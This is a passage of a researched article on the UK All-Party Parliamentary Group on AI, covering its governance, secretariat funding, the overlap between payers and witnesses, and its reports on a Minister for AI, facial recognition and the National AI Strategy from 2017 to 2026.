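# The reports of the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI: findings, recommendations and reception, 2017–2026

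## How the group works and how its reports are made

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of British MPs and members of the House of Lords that began work in January 2017 to examine the economic, social and ethical effects of AI. The group invites people from companies, universities and public bodies to speak at evidence meetings in Parliament. Its secretariat, the think tank Big Innovation Centre, then writes a report on each meeting, usually with findings and recommendations for government.

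The group's reports have a much weaker standing than those of a parliamentary committee. A reader could easily mistake them for committee reports, because the group may call its work "parliamentary" and put a portcullis badge on it.

### An all-party group is not a committee

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) needs a subject and at least 20 members from the two Houses. *APPGs* (2025), by the charity mySociety, counted 482 of them in May 2025. *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), by the House of Commons Committee on Standards, says they "are not official parliamentary bodies". Registration lets a group use the APPG badge, call itself parliamentary and book rooms on the parliamentary estate. In return, it must have an MP as chair, hold at least two formal meetings a year and declare what it receives from outsiders.

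A select committee belongs to the House that appoints it. One example is the Committee on Standards, which can order an MP to attend and hand over documents. It published a first report on all-party groups on 29 April 2022, and the Leader of the House of Commons sent it the government's response on 5 September. In the Lords, the Liaison Committee's report on AI, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, also received a government response, and both appear on the page for the committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* inquiry.

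The government does not have to respond to an APPG report. Ministers can adopt its advice, quote it or ignore it, and their silence is not evidence of whether anyone in Whitehall read it.

Select committee and APPG reports also differ in who is responsible for the text. The minutes of the Committee on Standards for 28 March 2023 record that the 13 members present read the draft paragraph by paragraph and agreed to all twenty. APPGs have no such procedure. w4mp's *Guide to All Party Parliamentary Groups*, written for MPs' staff, warns that an outside sponsor may have co-written an APPG's report, whereas only MPs sign off a select committee's.

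### Officers, secretariat and advisory board

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, chaired the APPG AI from its first years until he lost his seat in the 2024 general election. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, succeeded him. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has been co-chair throughout. The group once had many vice chairs. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, which reproduces the group's entries in the official register, lists fifteen officers as leaving on 13 December 2023, soon after new rules limited every APPG to four officers.

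Big Innovation Centre, under its chief executive, Professor Birgitte Andersen, has been the secretariat since 2017. In a brochure, APPG AI (2026) describes the secretariat's job as delivering the programme, organising the outputs and handling advocacy and outreach. The brochure divides the group's governance into four parts: officers, secretariat, parliamentary members and a "permanent advisory board".

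Board members help the officers shape strategy and offer direction for the group's work. Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* page shows 24 board members, none of them an MP or peer. Seventeen come from organisations that the official register lists as paying for the secretariat in 2024–25, including Deloitte, BT, Santander and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Others come from organisations not on that list, such as Meta and the University of Surrey.

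On its website, Big Innovation Centre calls the APPG AI "the only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI within Parliament. The wording in an older membership leaflet, APPG AI (2023), was "the permanent authoritative voice", without "only". The rules do not support "permanent" or "authoritative", because an APPG must elect its officers every year and has no authority to speak for either House. The group has lasted, though, and it outlived the Lords' special committee on AI. It is also not the only voice on AI in Parliament, since the Commons has a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, an official body whose remit includes AI.

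The other claim appears in APPG AI's *Parliamentary Brief Feedback on AI White Paper* (2023), where the secretariat wrote that "Parliament has appointed Big Innovation Centre" to its role. The group itself chose the centre. Under the rules, an APPG must register any outside organisation that provides its secretariat, but neither House has a part in choosing one. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* reproduces the register's wording for June 2025, which is that the centre "acts as the group's secretariat". The Committee on Standards recommended that nobody registered as an external secretariat should hold a parliamentary pass.

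### From evidence meeting to report

The brief on the government's AI White Paper, its March 2023 plan for regulating AI, shows how a report is made. Before the meeting, the secretariat surveyed the group's members on Pavilion, its online platform. Metcalfe and Lord Clement-Jones chaired the meeting in June 2023, where six speakers gave evidence. George Farrer, the project manager at Big Innovation Centre, wrote up the meeting as rapporteur. The centre posts finished briefs on Pavilion and in its own media centre, and sends them to policymakers.

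A brief can contain at least three kinds of statement: what speakers told the meeting, how members answered a survey, and the rapporteur's interpretation of both. Only the speakers' opinions are attributed to named people. When someone writes that "the APPG AI recommends" a measure, the recommendation's wording usually comes from the secretariat.

The form of the reports has changed several times:

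- In 2017 the secretariat published a theme report for each evidence meeting.
- From 2020 to 2023 it wrote parliamentary briefs, with a summary and recommendations followed by the speakers' statements, and sometimes a member survey.
- From 2024 it moved towards transcripts with a summary. APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025), on a ninety-minute meeting in the House of Lords that January, is in this form, though an introductory note warns that "not all points are addressed".
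- In 2026 the briefs set out "implications" for each audience.

The labels varied between reports. APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025), for example, presents its findings as "action fields" for policy and stakeholder groups. The drift from recommendations to implications seems to make it harder to trace what became of the advice, because a department can accept or refuse a recommendation that names it but has no obvious way to refuse an implication.

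The reports identify the chairs, the rapporteur and the publisher, but not who approved the recommendations. They contain no record of MPs and peers agreeing to the text, by vote or otherwise. The general rules for APPGs help only a little. An APPG must keep minutes good enough to show what decisions it made, so a formal adoption ought to be recorded there. The standard notice required on the cover of every APPG report ends by attributing the views in it to "the group". Under the House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct*, the MP who chairs an APPG must make sure that the group and its secretariat keep to the rules. This makes the chair answerable for the group's conduct, but it does not show that the chair, or any other parliamentarian, endorsed a given recommendation.

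### Who pays

Outside organisations have paid for most of this by paying Big Innovation Centre, whose work the group registers as a benefit in kind. Parallel Parliament lists no direct gifts of money to the group. The first register entry, from January 2017, names seven payers: Barclays, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG, the law firm Olswang, BP and Oxford University. The entries for the two years from January 2018 name only Big Innovation Centre as the source. Payers are named again in 2020, when there were thirteen, including Microsoft and Oracle. From 2021 there were seven again, mostly professional services firms, along with the British Standards Institution. Deloitte appears in every entry that names payers.

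The list of payers was longest after the 2024 election. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* for February 2026 preserves an entry with nineteen payers for the year from October 2024 and a value of between £90,001 and £91,500. One of them was Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The sum was large, but the secretariat of the all-party group on carbon monoxide was worth more in the same year, at over £127,000.

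After that year ended, the group's benefits were listed as "None" for a time. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* for April 2026 then shows a new benefit of between £49,501 and £51,000, for a secretariat from 26 January to 20 October 2026. The entry names Big Innovation Centre as the source and lists no other funders. Since an APPG must register any third party that funds its secretariat, this implies that the centre was paying for it itself.

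The register does not list every sponsor. In a programme from September 2023, APPG AI (2023) thanked thirteen sponsors, while the register entry from January that year lists seven payers. The January 2024 entry lists the same seven, which suggests that the difference is not due to sponsors joining later in 2023. Perhaps the others supported something besides the secretariat.

### How often payers give evidence

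The table counts the funders who spoke at six meetings, using the register entry in force on the day of each. This is a rough test of how closely the funders are connected to the reports.

| Evidence meeting | Payers in the register | Speakers | Speakers from payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| October 2021 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| March 2022 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| June 2023 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| January 2025 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
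| June 2025 | 19 | 4 | 3 |

The June 2020 meeting was about facial recognition, and none of its seven speakers came from a payer. In October 2021 the two were from the British Standards Institution and the law firm Osborne Clarke. In June 2023 the one was Sulabh Soral of Deloitte, who also sits on the advisory board. The January 2025 meeting, on AI in the public sector, heard from Favom, Capgemini and Cognizant. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2026), the report of the June 2025 meeting, has evidence from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander, and from one body that was not paying, North Yorkshire Council. (The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, opened that meeting and is not in the count.)

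Payers supplied 5 of 24 speakers in the four earlier meetings and 6 of 10 in the two from 2025. Six meetings are too few to establish a trend, and overlap is more likely with a list of nineteen payers than with a list of seven. A partner at Osborne Clarke spoke at the 2026 horizon-scanning meeting, according to APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), but the April register listed no payers, so a comparable count cannot be made for that year.

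Overlap of this kind shows closeness but not influence. A bank's head of AI risk may be a sensible person to ask about privacy, and might have given the same evidence if the bank had paid nothing. Showing influence would require finding a recommendation that a payer wanted and the other evidence did not support, and then showing that the payment had something to do with it, which the speaker lists cannot do.

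### The criticism of outside funding, and the reply

Concern about such arrangements predates the APPG AI and extends well beyond it. The Speakers' Working Group on All-Party Groups (2012), whose members included Lord Clement-Jones, reviewed the whole system and saw nothing in it for which the Houses should apologise. A decade later the Committee on Standards still thought the groups valuable, but feared that, left unchecked, they could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies in effect buying access to parliamentarians and influence over them. mySociety says on its *WhoFundsThem* pages that APPGs have no formal powers, but that politicians listen there, which makes them "key sites for lobbying". Neither the Committee nor mySociety was writing about the APPG AI in particular.

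The committee considered banning outside secretariats, but it found little support for this in either House and the government was also opposed, so it chose disclosure. It proposed light duties for groups that take nothing from outside and heavier ones for any group that receives more than £1,500 a year. A group above that threshold must publish an annual report. Its annual meeting must be chaired by an MP from outside the group, nominated by the Speaker, and attended by at least eight members. Its four officers are jointly liable for complying with these extra rules. No group may have a secretariat that a foreign government provides or funds. Hansard's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) records that on 19 July 2023 the minister Johnny Mercer moved that the Commons approve the new rules with effect from 16 October. They replaced a system based on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards'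 *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015). The APPG AI's secretariat was worth about £90,000, which put the group far above the threshold for the stricter rules.

Big Innovation Centre responds in a single sentence on its website, saying that it and the groups it serves "have always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines". The register partly supports this, since for most years anyone can look up who paid. But following the rules does not fully answer the committee's concern, because they allow companies to fund a secretariat that writes a group's reports. On the same web page, the centre invites industry partners to come forward and offers participants "a unique opportunity to impact" the regulatory landscape.

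## 2017 to 2019: the first reports and the call for a Minister for AI

The APPG AI held seven evidence meetings in 2017. At the end of the year, its secretariat summarised the results in a short document, *Findings 2017*, whose main recommendation was that the government appoint a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office. The government did not appoint one. Many of the document's smaller proposals overlapped with plans ministers had already announced, so it is hard to say how much credit the group deserves for what followed.

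### The seven theme reports

The theme reports, in order of meeting, were:

1. *What is AI?*
2. *Ethics and Legal in AI*, subtitled "Decision Making and Moral Issues"
3. *Ethics and Legal in AI*, subtitled "Data Capitalism"
4. *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models*
5. *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI*
6. *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs*
7. *International Perspective and Exemplars*, which does not seem to be online

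Niki Iliadis of Big Innovation Centre was the rapporteur for most of these reports. She often wrote that "the group" had agreed or concluded something, usually meaning everyone at the meeting. Of the 105 people APPG AI counted at the meeting on markets, six were parliamentarians and the rest came from companies, universities and government departments.

The reports on decision-making, data and governance are the ones that bear on regulation.

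The March meeting on decision-making covered which decisions people should hand to machines and who is responsible for the results. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, argued that nobody should ever let a machine decide to use violent force on a person. Dave Raggett of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, accepted unexplainable systems for braking a car to avoid a pedestrian, but not for deciding on mortgages or a disabled person's benefits. Ben Taylor, chief executive of the software company Rainbird, wanted an "audit trail" so that anyone could retrace a decision step by step.

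Attendees agreed that humans must be liable, but disagreed about which ones. Sharkey thought that developers should not have immunity. Others asked who would build AI if it might expose them to a manslaughter charge. According to APPG AI, most attendees thought the company should be liable. Iliadis's vaguer action point called for "accountability frameworks" with clear guidelines on who is liable for what, but did not mention companies.

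### Where the Data Charter came from

In June the group considered whether Britain needed new data law. Clive Gringras, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought it did not. He pointed out that the Data Protection Act of 1984 had covered digital files but not paper ones, so people whose privacy was breached on paper had no remedy. He said a law written only for AI would repeat the mistake, and companies would spend their time arguing that their products fell outside the definition. Stewart Room of PwC also preferred "soft structures" to legislation. Both men worked for firms that helped to pay for the group's secretariat (CMS had merged with Olswang that year), but Gringras's argument is still a good one.

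Mark Skilton of Warwick Business School wanted new rules, including a charter on the use of data. Maria Ioannidou, a competition lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, warned against "bold pronouncements about a 'Data Charter'" before anyone had worked out what existing law covered.

The charter was also Big Innovation Centre's own proposal. Its chief executive, Birgitte Andersen, argued in the same report that people should share their data by default. She gave the example of driverless cars, where anyone who opted out of sharing data would not be allowed on the road. A charter would make people more willing to share their data by telling them what others could do with it.

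Iliadis wrote that "most agreed" on two steps, first studying the existing law and then building a charter. The evidence printed in the report offers little support for the charter. *Findings 2017* reverses the order, making the charter its first recommendation on data and the study of existing law its last. The theme report proposed a charter that would educate the public and set a standard of transparency, whereas *Findings 2017* proposed one that "opens and releases data", which is closer to Andersen's version. This is the clearest case from 2017 of a recommendation that came more from the secretariat than from the witnesses.

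### Governance inside organisations

Eight speakers gave evidence at the September meeting on governance, and most of the group's later advice on accountability can be traced to them.

Julian Huppert, a former MP, described the most concrete arrangement, an independent review panel he chaired at DeepMind Health, part of Google's parent company. The panel had a budget for its own investigations, wide access to the company's work and freedom to publish its findings. Huppert knew of no other private organisation trying to be so open. The example also showed how fragile such panels are, because this one was wound up after Google announced in November 2018 that it was absorbing DeepMind's health team.

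Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argued that a neural network can be audited even if nobody understands its internal numbers, just as an auditor checks an accountant's work without examining the accountant's neurons. She also wanted to keep ordinary product liability for AI, because more lenient rules for companies with unpredictable systems would reward bad engineering.

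Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, asked for a public body to oversee both data and AI. He thought it crucial that the body have AI in its name and mandate from the start.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made the most specific request, asking Britain to let people contest decisions made "solely or predominantly" by algorithm and to make the right to an explanation binding. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to take effect, let people contest a decision only if it was "solely automated", so a company could get round it by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. Wachter added that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, although the March theme report had said it did. Neither proposal appeared in the action points or in *Findings 2017*, which recommended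 only more research on data law.

APPG AI also recorded that "the panel agreed that the Government should begin regulating now," but the speakers' statements hardly support this. Huppert worried about rules that were too tight as well as too lax, Kate Devlin of Goldsmiths wanted regulation to wait for evidence of harm, and Krishna Sood of Microsoft mainly asked the government to implement GDPR and invest in research and skills.

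### *Findings 2017*

In *Findings 2017*, APPG AI (2017) set the proposed minister five objectives:

- to bring forward a roadmap for using AI to improve the economy and society across the country;
- to coordinate six new bodies and teams: the Government Office for AI, the AI Council, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the GovTech Catalyst, the Future Sectors Team and Tech Nation;
- to oversee and champion the use of AI in government and the wider country;
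- to keep public faith in the technology high;
- to keep the UK globally competitive in AI.

The proposed minister's role was mostly to promote AI. The brief would have included accountability, but none of the objectives involves restraining a company or a department. It is unclear who first proposed the post, since the action points from the three governance meetings do not mention a minister. One possible model is the United Arab Emirates, which appointed a minister of state for AI in October 2017. The group's meeting on international examples was on 30 October 2017, according to the programme from APPG AI (2017).

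Beneath the main recommendation were 25 numbered calls for action in six areas.

| Focus area | Calls | Main proposals | Bodies or schemes given work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | National Data Charter; public sector access to private data | Intellectual Property Office, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, data trusts |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Universal Basic Infrastructure; a target date | None |
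| Skills | 4 | AI at every level of education; better-trained computing teachers | National Retraining Scheme, National Centre for Computing Education |
| Innovation and entrepreneurship | 4 | Incentives for small firms to adopt AI | AI Council, Office for AI, Innovate UK |
| Trade | 3 | A trade body for AI exports; research on double taxation | AI Council, Tech Nation |
| Accountability | 5 | Standard records; audits; ethics boards; an international forum | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |

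The National Data Charter was to define how organisations could use and reuse data, on both economic and ethical grounds. The secretariat suggested that the Intellectual Property Office draft it. This was an odd choice for a document about personal data, since Britain already had an Information Commissioner.

Universal Basic Infrastructure meant a guarantee that every region would have reliable physical and digital networks, including 5G and full-fibre broadband. The government would set a date for finishing it, "such as 2025 for the basic version". The Industrial Strategy Commission, an independent inquiry run by two universities, had used the term "Universal Basic Infrastructure" a few weeks before the group did.

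The document called for organisations to be accountable for the decisions made by the algorithms they use. They would keep records in a standard form, showing each step of a decision, much as Taylor had suggested in March. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would set up audits and act as a "watchdog". Companies would get incentives to create ethics boards, though the secretariat did not specify the incentives or the powers a board should have.

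Eight of the 25 calls assigned work to bodies or schemes that the government had only just announced or agreed to set up. Three more assigned work to older bodies, the Intellectual Property Office and Innovate UK. The timing explains the emphasis on new bodies. *Findings 2017* refers to the government's Industrial Strategy, published in late November, so the secretariat was writing before the new institutions had settled duties, which was a sensible time to suggest some. The later existence of an AI Council or a data ethics centre is no evidence that the group's advice worked, because the government already planned to create both.

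The proposed charter, standard records, audits and minister went beyond the government's plans, as did the call for public bodies to have access to private companies' data.

### The Hall-Pesenti review and the Lords committee

The proposal for an AI Council came from *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, which the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti wrote at the government's request and published in October 2017. Its 18 recommendations were mainly about skills, research, access to data and business use of AI. They included "data trusts", which are agreed arrangements for sharing data safely between organisations. *Findings 2017* took both the council and the trusts as settled and gave them more to do. The two documents differ most on accountability. Hall and Pesenti asked the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute for a framework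 on explaining AI decisions, but did not propose a watchdog.

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, in June 2017. The APPG AI's secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, drew on the group's first four meetings and their theme reports in its *Written Evidence Submitted to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2017), one of more than 200 written submissions. The committee's report, *AI in the UK*, came out in April 2018. Its chapter on leadership covers the AI Council, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, three of the bodies that the proposed minister was to coordinate.

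The same man chaired the APPG AI and the Lords committee, but this does not show that the group shaped the committee's report. He could have carried ideas in either direction, and both inquiries heard from the same small circle of British AI experts. They also disagreed on the central question of whether to regulate AI immediately. According to the theme report on governance, the APPG's panel wanted regulation at once. The Lords committee concluded that AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at that stage, and proposed five ethical principles as the basis for a voluntary code across all sectors.

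The government responded to the Lords report in June 2018. It pointed to "the AI institutions Government is setting up" as a way to build public confidence in AI, and named the same three bodies.

The APPG AI also had connections to ministers. A leaflet from September 2018 listed Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, whose department was responsible for the Industrial Strategy, and Margot James, the digital minister, among the group's members (Big Innovation Centre, 2018). It also listed Peter Kyle, who ran the science department in 2024–25. Their membership does not mean that any of them read the reports.

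### What became of the minister and the new bodies

Other parliamentarians had already asked for a central body to coordinate AI policy. In 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as TechRadar's *UK tech committee* reported. Stephen Metcalfe went on to chair the committee before the 2017 election. In May 2018 the committee recommended a minister to make sure that public bodies used algorithms fairly and transparently, a narrower job than the one proposed in *Findings 2017*.

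The APPG AI itself seems to have dropped the idea. In *The Role of Emerging Technology in Transforming Government in the UK*, a speech that the secretariat published as a pamphlet, Clement-Jones (2020) mentioned the Commons committee's proposal for a minister but not his own group's.

No minister had AI in their title until 2023, when Viscount Camrose became Minister for AI and Intellectual Property in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Feryal Clark followed in 2024 as Minister for AI and Digital Government, and Kanishka Narayan in 2025 as Minister for AI and Online Safety. All three were junior ministers in that department, whereas the group had wanted the post in the Cabinet Office, presumably because a minister there is better placed to get other departments to act. The AI Taskforce reported at the centre of government in 2026 would be closer to the location the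 group wanted, but it is not a ministerial post.

By then most of the bodies the minister was meant to coordinate had gone. The UK Government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* reported in 2019 that the AI Council had a chair, the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, and that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was running. The council stopped work in 2023. Tech Nation lost its government grant and closed the same year, though a private company later revived the name. The science department absorbed the Office for AI, and in 2024 it renamed the data ethics centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

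The centre never became the watchdog that *Findings 2017* had asked for. Ministers described it as advisory from the beginning, which meant it could recommend audits but not force companies to undergo them. A Commons committee report quotes their April 2018 promise to put the centre "on a statutory footing in due course", but no such law followed. Replying to a consultation on the centre, the UK Government said that existing law and regulators already provided "the essential foundations" and that the centre's job was to find the gaps.

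The proposal for standard records of algorithmic decisions fared somewhat better. In 2021 the government published a standard form for recording how public bodies use algorithms. The group had wanted such records to cover private companies, but the form does not. It followed the data ethics centre's own recommendation, so any link to *Findings 2017* is distant at best.

### The outputs of 2018 and 2019

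The group kept the same six focus areas for 2018 and promised more evidence meetings, reports and a roadmap. Few of the results are easy to find online.

One surviving report is *Learning to Learn*, a long report on skills in which Iliadis (2018) argued that in an unpredictable job market the most important skill is the ability to acquire new ones. She recommended that the government build this into schools and the National Retraining Scheme, teach AI ethics within science and technology courses, and fund research into which skills each industry would lack. The accountancy firm KPMG, one of the group's funders, backed the report, and two of its staff contributed to it. In a foreword, the KPMG partner Robert Bolton described "Workforce Shaping", a planning method that the firm uses with its clients. KPMG's name is on every page, so readers could see the connection.

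The other large output was a survey of the British AI industry, which Big Innovation Centre produced with the analysts Deep Knowledge Analytics and input from the APPG AI. It ran to 2,200 pages and profiled 1,000 companies and 600 investors, according to Open Access Government's *Surging AI Industry in the UK* (2018). The survey ranked Britain third in the world and put total investment in its AI businesses at more than $5 billion. Clement-Jones released it on 24 October, five days before the Budget, according to Big Innovation Centre's *Strong State of Artificial Intelligence in the U.K* (2018). Andersen used the release to press the Chancellor for more investment. Clement-Jones compared the industry's growth to the Cambrian explosion, and the trade press repeated the comparison, including in the headline of Information Age's *Is this the Cambrian Explosion of AI in the UK?*

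This is almost certainly the survey that Clement-Jones mentioned in his pamphlet. He drew a less cheerful conclusion from it, that the use of AI in British public services was relatively underdeveloped.

The pamphlet is also the best surviving guide to the group's work in 2019. It is dated March 2020 and labelled as a speech from 2 October 2019, but Clement-Jones must have revised it, because he discusses a Dutch court ruling from February 2020. He called data governance one of the pillars of the group's past year. Witnesses had raised biased datasets, the dominance of a few data-rich companies and people's lack of control over their own information. Roger Taylor had told the group how the data ethics centre, which he chaired, might help to set up data trusts.

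Clement-Jones's view of regulation had shifted since the Lords report. He now thought that guidelines might not be enough where civil liberties were at stake, and that "governance may need to give way to regulation even in the public sector."

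## 2020 to early 2024: facial recognition, the National AI Strategy and the AI White Paper

From 2020 the APPG AI's secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, called for regulation more firmly than it had in *Findings 2017*. In 2020 it wanted a legal framework and an oversight body for facial recognition. In 2022 it wrote that AI regulation was "definitely required", and in 2023 it urged the government to turn the principles in its AI White Paper into enforceable laws. Ministers preferred a voluntary approach. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on facial recognition, but Britain still appears to have no general law on AI.

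### Two panels on facial recognition

The group held two meetings on facial recognition, sixteen months apart, and Désirée Remmert of Big Innovation Centre wrote up both. Much of the argument was about live facial recognition, which compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people in real time.

Five of the seven speakers at the first meeting, in June 2020, were academics or campaigners. Remmert concluded in Big Innovation Centre's *Face and Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2020) that existing law left gaps and that Britain needed "a clear regulatory framework and oversight body". The framework would cover the quality of training data, regular audits, and the collection and storage of biometric data. Public bodies and companies would have to disclose where they used the technology.

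Two speakers argued that making the software more accurate would not settle whether anyone should use it. Matthias Spielkamp, who ran the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, said that even if a system identified everyone on a high street without error, the authorities could still use it to single out people of colour. Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics said that accuracy was partly a problem of policing itself, because better software would be of limited help if officers already tended to treat black people as suspects. She also cited trials in London that produced 8 correct identifications out of 42.

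Remmert quoted both of them at length, but her first recommendation, representative training data to "guarantee accurate results", does not answer their objection. She left the question of legitimacy to a "public conversation".

Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, wanted a ban on live facial recognition. She described seeing four plain-clothes officers in London stop a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform and demand his fingerprints after the software misidentified him. Her call for a ban appears only in her statement at the back of the brief. Remmert's summary does not quote her or mention a ban as an option, although Spielkamp had also listed one, along with a moratorium.

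The brief's oversight proposals are closest to those of Matt Celuszak, whose company, Element Human, had built emotion recognition software. He asked for a watchdog, auditors to check algorithms for bias, and severe penalties for agencies that misused facial recognition. Remmert adopted the first two but not the penalties. Carlo had told the meeting that companies selling this technology want regulation because it is "a life raft" for a dangerous product. She also wanted regulation, but for other biometric technology, and the brief is closer to Celuszak's position than to hers. Pressure from the group's funders does not explain this, since none of them spoke and Remmert mentioned the international criticism of one, Microsoft, for its research with a Chinese military-run university.

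In August 2020, between the two meetings, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The campaigner Ed Bridges had brought the case.

At the second panel, in October 2021, Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, said that the software alerts an officer to a possible match, the officer decides what to do, and the system immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data. She said the Bridges case had confirmed that the police could rely on their common law powers. The panel had no campaign group on it. The other speakers were from the British Security Industry Association, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the law firm Osborne Clarke, the University of Leicester and Omni Telemetry, a company that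 collects data on how buildings are used.

In Big Innovation Centre's *National Security* (2021), Remmert wrote that the speakers "agree" that live facial recognition can make an important contribution to national security if it is safe, transparent and supported by the public, but their statements differed more than this suggests. Chiswick and Pauline Norstrom, of the security industry association, argued for the technology. Lucy Holmes of Omni Telemetry thought it could help but that the public did not yet trust it enough. Peter Waggett of the BSI spoke about technical standards, and Ivan Tyukin, a mathematician at Leicester, spoke mostly about how to attack such systems. The finding also partly reflects how the group framed its question. It had asked which rules would "guarantee the secure deployment" of the technology, and so had assumed that it would be used.

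The recommendations have less to do with the police and the security industry. Most of them follow Tyukin, who wanted protection for training data and models, a code of conduct for developers, public consultation, and clear responsibility for errors. He warned that an attacker could tamper with a model so that it worked normally until it received one particular input.

The call for consistent rules for state and private use came from John Buyers of Osborne Clarke. He counted nine statutes and five regulators that might apply to facial recognition, and said his firm's advice had led one large technology provider to pause plans for checkout-free shops that recognise customers' faces. Osborne Clarke helped fund the group, and its clients would have gained from simpler rules. But Norstrom, whose association was not a funder, also complained that no single law covered the technology.

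Remmert left out the specific requests of the police and the security industry. Chiswick wanted a code of practice for any new police technology, and Norstrom wanted separate legislation on surveillance cameras and live facial recognition, in line with the EU's proposed rules for high-risk AI. On this point, the trade body asked for something more definite than the brief did.

### The law on police use in late 2026

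England and Wales still have no statute specifically governing police use of facial recognition. Police rely on common law powers, limited by human rights, equality and data protection law. They now use the technology far more than before. In October 2025, Carlo told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) that her group estimated police had scanned around 3 million faces so far that year. She said that fewer than one scan in a thousand led to an identification and an arrest.

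The government now intends to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a statutory framework with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over the existing oversight roles and have powers to enforce standards. The paper also promises measures to keep the rules for police and private companies consistent.

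William Webster, the independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also listed what was missing from it, including the tests for necessity and proportionality, the new body's budget, and how the promised code for businesses would be enforced. The government had not yet laid its Police Reform Bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. The bill would apply to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

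The plan closely resembles the main requests in the two briefs: a legal framework and an oversight body from 2020, and consistency between state and private use from 2021. This resemblance is weak evidence that the briefs influenced the plan. The Home Office attributes its proposals to a public consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults, and talks with police, regulators, academics and civil society groups. The Court of Appeal's judgment and years of campaigning had also put pressure on ministers. Some people from the group did appear in more official settings. When Carlo addressed the human rights committee, the members present included Alex Sobel, an MP whom the APPG AI had listed as a member the year before. But Carlo hardly needed the 2020 brief to make her argument.

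### The National AI Strategy brief

The government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021. It had three "pillars": investing in AI for the long term, spreading the benefits across sectors and regions, and governing the technology effectively. Five speakers gave the group their opinions of it in March 2022, and all of them welcomed it. George Farrer, the rapporteur, made six recommendations in Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022):

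1. Create a "skills pipeline" for AI, starting in primary and secondary schools.
2. Open the field to people of every gender, race, class and academic background.
3. Make government departments work together on AI, and involve outside groups.
4. Consult widely on standards, and use them to support regulation.
5. Increase spending on research and development.
6. Improve data governance, and use national data for the country's benefit.

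All five speakers supported the first. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said good machine learning researchers could sometimes earn ten times their university salary in industry. He also said only 37 black students had achieved the top grade in A-level further maths in 2016, a subject that helps applicants get into leading computer science courses.

The fourth recommendation had much less support than Farrer's wording suggests. He wrote that regulation "is definitely required" and that "self-regulation does not work with AI". Wooldridge had similarly said that regulation was needed because self-regulation "clearly isn't working in a number of areas", but he was sceptical of a general AI law like the one the EU was proposing. He wanted rules about what people use the technology for, a position the secretariat adopted in 2026.

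Scott Steedman of the BSI wanted "as minimum regulation as possible", with strict rules only where the risk was high and guidance or voluntary standards for the rest. Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce assumed there would be a regulatory framework and asked for it to take account of industrial uses, such as the safety of products AI had helped to design. Wendy Hall, co-author of the 2017 review, mentioned only that a white paper on governance was coming. Sara El-Hanfy of Innovate UK did not discuss regulation.

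Only one of the five speakers, Wooldridge, argued outright that AI needed regulation, and he opposed the most prominent example of it. Farrer seems to have combined Wooldridge's case for regulation with Steedman's case for standards, in a sentence that neither would probably have written. The members' survey gives Farrer some support, since 53% of respondents thought governance should be the strategy's priority, but the brief does not give the number of respondents.

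### The White Paper and its critics

The AI White Paper of March 2023 proposed no new AI law and no new regulator. Existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, would apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, which includes security and reliability
- transparency, which includes being able to explain what a system does
- fairness
- accountability, with proper oversight of each system
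- redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have harm put right.

A central team in government would monitor risks and help regulators to act consistently.

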